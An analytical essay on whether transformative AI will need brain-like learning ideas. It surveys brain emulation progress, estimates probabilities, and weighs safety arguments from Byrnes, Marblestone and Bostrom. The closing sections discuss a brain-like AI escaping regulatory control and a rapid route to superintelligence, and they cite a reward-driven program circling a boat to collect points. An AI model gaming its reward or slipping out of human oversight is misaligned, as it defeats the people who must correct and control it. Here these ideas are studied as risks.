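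The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy things, because its designers kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. But it shows that a model can help prove the Riemann hypothesis while related models miscount mugs. Lean catches the mistakes in mathematics, but a person often has to catch them in a warehouse or a hospital, which limits how much work a company can hand over to AI.

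Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless consider AI a transformative technology. They expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the timing of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A drug that AI discovers in an afternoon, for instance, would still need years of clinical trials. If they are right, closing the learning gaps would speed up the transformation less than the premise suggests.

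Dwarkesh disagrees. He borrows Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants start contributing to an economy almost immediately, without waiting for its institutions to change. An AI that learned as people do could read a company's entire message history in minutes and should fit in even faster. He therefore blames slow adoption on what the models can't do. The argument is persuasive for ordinary office jobs, where companies hire strangers all the time, but less so for medicine, where even a brilliant immigrant would have to wait for clinical trial results.

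### Stronger everywhere, or only in places

Byrnes used to say that LLMs would plateau. He withdrew the word in early 2026 because it implies that they will stop improving at everything, whereas even chess programs keep getting better at chess. He now claims that on some dimensions LLMs will never be as capable as a human brain.

He illustrates it by imagining millions of LLMs in a sealed box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new data from outside. People in a similar position invented language, science and the modern economy. He doesn't think the LLMs would, because they couldn't keep building new concepts on their earlier ones. When a model trains on its own conclusions, he expects it to absorb its mistakes along with its discoveries and gradually get worse. Lean prevents this in mathematics by rejecting false results before anyone builds on them, but he points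 out that people developed mathematics without such a tool.

His revised claim is more plausible than the old one, but it gives premise 3 less support. A model without this ability could still do an enormous amount of valuable work, including, as Byrnes accepts, most everyday programming. Asked whether AI would take over 80% of today's salaried jobs within a few years, he said he would bet against it, though without much confidence.

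Hassabis also set a higher bar than transformation when he gave even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. He was talking about AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Such a system would surely transform the economy, but AI could also do so without meeting his definition, through common tasks, checkable research and a great deal of human supervision. The chance that today's methods are enough for transformation must therefore be at least as high as the chance that they are enough for AGI, which he puts at about half.

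## What a return of the brain route would do to the order of technologies

If AI still needs a big idea or two, it matters when they arrive and where they come from, because the technologies that come first determine what people have to work with later. Marblestone gave Patel the example of training a network both to label a picture "cat" and to predict the brain activity of a person looking at it. The extra task might lead the network to represent cats as people do and make it harder to fool. Marblestone thinks developers would already be training AI on brain signals if every iPhone were also a brain scanner. But powerful graphics chips came before portable brain scanners, so developers used text and labelled pictures.

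The order also affects safety. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that people should try to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that they are ready in time. He applied this to whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain into software in enough detail that the copy works as the original does. An emulated person would have human motives and might be easier to understand than an invented AI. But emulations would probably build such an AI anyway, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman had earlier explored a more hopeful version, in which emulations serve as a platform for building safe AI. For example, trusted researchers might make fast copies of themselves and solve the safety problems first.

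### Four sequences

These arguments predate LLMs. Today there are four main orders to consider.

1. Current methods reach transformative AI first. LLMs and their close relatives change the economy while nobody knows how the brain learns. By then people have had years to study how LLMs go wrong, and training one takes a data centre too big to hide.
2. Machine-learning researchers reinvent a brain-like learner. It learns from little data and keeps learning, but its developers found it by experiment. They may know nothing about how the brain gives such a learner tolerable motives.
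3. Neuroscience supplies the key idea. Someone discovers how the brain learns, and engineers build on the discovery. They probably know something about the rest of the brain too.
4. Whole brain emulation comes first. The first human-level machine is a copy of a human brain, and the people who made it may not fully understand how it works.

An ordering is neuroscience-first only if a discovery about the brain supplies the key idea or brain emulation comes first. A learning algorithm invented without drawing on neuroscience would not count, however closely it resembled the brain's.

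An LLM might also find the brain-like method. Marblestone told *Transformer* that a scaled-up model could invent a solution to continual learning "because it's a researcher", though he doubts this will happen soon. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects LLMs to help only in the way other research tools do, such as search engines or programming libraries. If Byrnes is wrong, LLMs would come first, then brain-like AI, and only then, perhaps, an understanding of the brain.

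### How the premises combine

For neuroscience to supply the key idea, three things have to be true together. We can write the chance of this as

*P* = *a* × *b* × *c*.

Here *a* is the chance that current methods fall short of transformative AI. If they do, *b* is the chance that AI then needs a brain-like idea. If it does, *c* is the chance that neuroscientists supply the idea before anyone finds it another way.

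The following numbers are illustrative. Hassabis gives even odds that AGI needs another big idea or two, and the chance for transformation is probably slightly lower, so suppose *a* is 40%. Suppose *b* is 50%, because the missing idea might look nothing like the brain. Suppose *c* is 20%, because machine-learning researchers have supplied most of the field's ideas and test new ones much faster. Then *P* is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 4%.

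The remaining 96% consists of a 60% chance that current methods are enough, a 20% chance that AI needs a new idea unlike anything in the brain, and a 16% chance that it needs a brain-like idea and someone outside neuroscience finds it first. The total chance that AI needs a brain-like idea is therefore 20%, and the chance that it needs one and gets it from neuroscience is 4%.

The table changes one chance at a time and keeps the other two at their starting values.

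| | Plausible range | Resulting *P* | *P* if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods fall short (*a*) | 20% to 50% | 2% to 5% | 10% |
| A brain-like idea is needed (*b*) | 25% to 80% | 2% to 6.4% | 8% |
| Neuroscience supplies it first (*c*) | 5% to 50% | 1% to 10% | 20% |

Doubling any of the three chances doubles the total, so the most important one is the one we know least about. That is *c*, on which reasonable people could disagree by a factor of ten. Yet most of the public argument concerns *a*, and proof that LLMs are a dead end would raise the total only from 4% to 10%. The total ranges from 0.25%, with all three chances at the bottom of their ranges, to 20%, with all three at the top.

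Readers can easily set *c* too low, because it applies only if current methods have already fallen short, and in that case neuroscientists would probably have had longer to work. A person could reasonably think that brain research has almost no chance of helping by 2030 but a fair chance of helping by 2045 if AI is still stuck. But a long stall would also give machine-learning researchers more time.

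The calculation leaves out emulation, because a good enough copy of a brain might work even if nobody had extracted the key idea from it.

### How far brain emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. A simulation only has to give the right outputs, while an emulation has to give them for the same internal reasons as the original. The report's example is an LLM trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if you asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would either recall the event or report that it had no such memory. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons describes emulation as copying the architecture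 that produced the behaviour.

In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons says that any brain emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, the changes that activity makes to the wiring, and the influence of hormones and non-neuronal cells. No model of any animal has all of these.

| Animal | Neurons | Most advanced work |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | A model that crawls but cannot learn |
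| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Recordings of 70,000 neurons in one fish, then a scan of the same brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete wiring, and a model of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | Models of single regions, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | A simplified model with guessed wiring |

The human model is much less advanced than it sounds. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated all 86 billion neurons of the human brain on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of normal speed. They simulated about five minutes of brain activity, which at that speed would have taken ten hours. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which is far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a fraction of its real number of synapses.

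Even the worm's neurons are difficult to record. The best recordings capture about half of them when the worm is held still and less than a third when it moves freely, because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls. No method can yet record every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain.

The most striking results have come from the fly. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). But Eon's fly can't learn anything, because its connections never change. In September researchers published the wiring of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons.

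So today's brain models have the same limitation that critics complain about in LLMs. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, treats this as the hardest part of the problem. A model with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but to stay faithful for longer it must change as the brain does. To learn the rules of that change, researchers would have to watch the same synapses over hours or days, which they can't do with a map of sliced tissue.

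Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways, and examine each one once at a chosen time. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be needed. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble someone who had been on drugs for years, since even sleeping badly or taking a common sedative can change what a person learns and remembers.

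Emulation is less of a shortcut than it seems. To build an emulation that keeps learning, researchers would need to know the rules by which synapses change with experience, which are much of what AI researchers hope to learn from neuroscience. They could perhaps copy those rules without understanding why they work, but they would still have to measure them.

Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years, given about $100 million. He puts the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, at around $1 billion, and the first human one in the late 2040s, at tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take another ten years and the human another 20 to 50. The human emulation would be a generic brain that combines data from many people, without any one person's memories. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate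 that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. A model trained to predict brain data could be valuable in medicine but still fall well short of an emulation.

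If AI needs until the 2050s, emulation could still come first. Otherwise it almost certainly won't.

### Brain science after transformative AI

AI may bring those dates forward, for example by reducing the work of tracing neurons through images of brain tissue. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that paying people to correct the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Google Research has since released PATHFINDER, a program that reduces the human correction by a factor of about 80. If the cost fell by the same factor, correction would cost roughly $90 million to $260 million.

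Schons doubts that AI can speed up the whole process this much, because many of the steps are physical. Brain tissue has to soak in chemicals for days at a time, and neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature. Suppose a project needs six years of analysis and four years of laboratory work, one after the other. If AI makes the analysis 100 times faster, the project still takes just over four years.

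*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* similarly estimates that a human emulation would take about another year even if AGI arrived tomorrow and did all the thinking. Six months might be possible if everything worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion on equipment. More realistically, researchers would want to test the process on whole mouse brains before destroying a human one.

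If this happens, the great advances in neuroscience will come after transformative AI and because of it. That would reverse the neuroscience-first ordering, even if the brain turned out to contain exactly the algorithm that critics of LLMs had predicted.

It would also undermine the plan for trusted people to copy themselves as emulations that would make AI safe. The copies would arrive after the AI, and they would be slow and expensive. The memo estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 high-end data-centre chips, mostly for their memory, at a cost of $40,000 an hour. It might run at up to five times human speed, which would lower the cost of an hour of human-speed thought to $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Developers might find ways to compress an emulation, but it would still have to compete with AI designed for the job.

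### Byrnes's case for alarm

The 20,000-chip estimate is for a machine that copies the brain's physical workings in some detail. Byrnes expects a machine that runs only the brain's learning algorithm to need something like one gaming graphics card, a prospect he finds frightening. *Foom & Doom 1* gives his reasons.

Byrnes guesses that such a machine could learn from scratch with a thousandth of the computation used to train LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so this would be 2 × 10²². Ten data-centre chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could finish in 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. This is close to his own guess of a couple of weeks on roughly that much hardware. On a single gaming card, training might take many months.

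He also expects that once the new approach had produced anything impressive, researchers would need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that can work things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on LLMs, the same stage takes millions of person-years.

Byrnes's reason is that LLMs and brains learn differently. An LLM gets useful abilities early by imitating human text, but Byrnes thinks it then has trouble going far beyond what people know. A brain-like learner would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared language created one, whereas an LLM trained without any grammatical text would not start producing grammar. A half-finished brain-like learner would therefore look useless next to an LLM, and few people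 would pay attention to it. By the time it could do serious intellectual work, most of the difficult research would be done. Its developers could then give it more neurons, run it faster and make copies of it.

Existing brain research could shorten the last stage further. Neuroscientists have published perhaps 100,000 papers on details of the brain that nobody can yet fit together, which Byrnes calls a "neuroscience overhang". If a discovery in machine learning revealed the main principle, engineers who got stuck could use this research to look up how the brain handles the problem. He expects superintelligence to arrive within two years of a time when the approach still seems irrelevant, and possibly within the same week.

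If Byrnes is right, governments could do little to control brain-like AI. Most proposals for regulating advanced AI rely on training needing enormous data centres, which inspectors can find. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could train a brain-like system once the method was known. He also considers the research leading up to it almost impossible to regulate, since it consists of people testing small models and publishing the results. He adds that campaigns against LLMs may even help this research, because researchers working on a replacement can agree that LLMs are bad and present their own work as safer. In 2025 he guessed that the new approach would arrive in 5 to 25 years.

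### Does learning from less data take less computing?

One reply to Byrnes is that methods that save data usually use more computation, as ensembles, repeated training and practice inside a world model all do. A critic who expects familiar methods to close most of the gap with people in sample efficiency estimates that training an AGI would take at least a thousand times the computation the best gaming card can provide. If so, training would still require large data centres, which governments could regulate.

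This reply is right about most of the methods we know. It applies less well to an algorithm that nobody has found, since a better design can save both data and computation, as training first on cellular automata did on a small scale. Byrnes also bases his estimate mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, rather than on how little data people need. The amount of computation is very uncertain. Joe Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was 10¹⁵ operations a second, about what ten high-end gaming cards can do at ordinary precision.

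The first commenter on Byrnes's essay has a better objection, which could hold even if Byrnes is right about where the technology ends up. Early versions of a new method are usually inefficient. The commenter expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will train a weaker system of the same kind on a large cluster and use it to automate much of AI research. Developers could also combine the new method with LLMs, or train it partly by imitation, and get useful results earlier than Byrnes expects. The main ideas behind LLMs would fit in a 30-page guide, but turning them into today's models took years of work. Even in Go, the commenter estimates that a program needed 30 to 300 times more computation to get from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play.

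If the first working version were 1,000 times less efficient than Byrnes predicts, training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as GPT-4. The big AI companies could easily do this, but a person with a gaming card could not. The world would probably get some warning, and regulators would have a limited number of companies to watch. But the warning might last only until someone improved the algorithm, so rules based on the size of data centres would delay the problem, not solve it.

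### Would brain-based AI be safer?

Marblestone wants far more money for neuroscience, but he told Transformer that an AI paradigm based on it "might be pretty dangerous". LLMs learn from an enormous amount of human writing, mostly by people with fairly normal values, and training can then make the models more honest and helpful. A system that learns from its own experience has only its reward to guide it, like the program that drove its boat in circles to collect points. Marblestone thinks we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising LLMs first.

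Copying the brain would not automatically fix this. Marblestone told Patel that even if a machine needs only a few innate drives to become intelligent, it would need many more to care about people as people do. Engineers could therefore reproduce human intelligence without the drives that make most people decent. Byrnes, when pressed for a number, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 90%, largely because he expects a new kind of AI with motives quite unlike those of today's models.

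In 2014, Bostrom had a related worry that research aimed at emulation might first produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows parts of the brain's design without reproducing a whole human mind.

The opposing case starts from the fact that people also learn from experience and reward, and most don't become ruthless. Something in the brain's reward system must help produce kindness, shame and the wish for other people's approval. Byrnes spends much of his time trying to identify it so that engineers could build something similar. The maps of several mammals' brains that Marblestone wants could help. Neuroscientists can study brains now, before there is a brain-like AI whose internals anyone could inspect.

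Emulation offers a more direct way to give a machine human values. This is why Schons first became interested in the subject, but the speed of AI progress has made him less sure of it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is even more sceptical. It points out that researchers can see inside an LLM much more easily and that people are not always trustworthy. It adds that an imperfect copy might be "effectively drunk or insane", and that even a perfect copy of a good person might behave badly in such strange circumstances.

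Whether a return to the brain would be welcome therefore depends on what it replaces. If the alternative is LLMs trained on human text, Marblestone's caution seems right, because we would be replacing a system whose faults we have studied for years with one we barely understand. If machine-learning researchers are going to reinvent a brain-like learner anyway, it would be much better if they knew how the brain produces good motives before they finish. This is a reason to study the brain's reward system before the cortex's learning algorithm. Neuroscientists may not be able to study the two completely separately, since a map of the connections between them would help with both.

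Funding brain research for this purpose probably wouldn't make AI arrive much sooner. The memo's rough estimate is that spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day.
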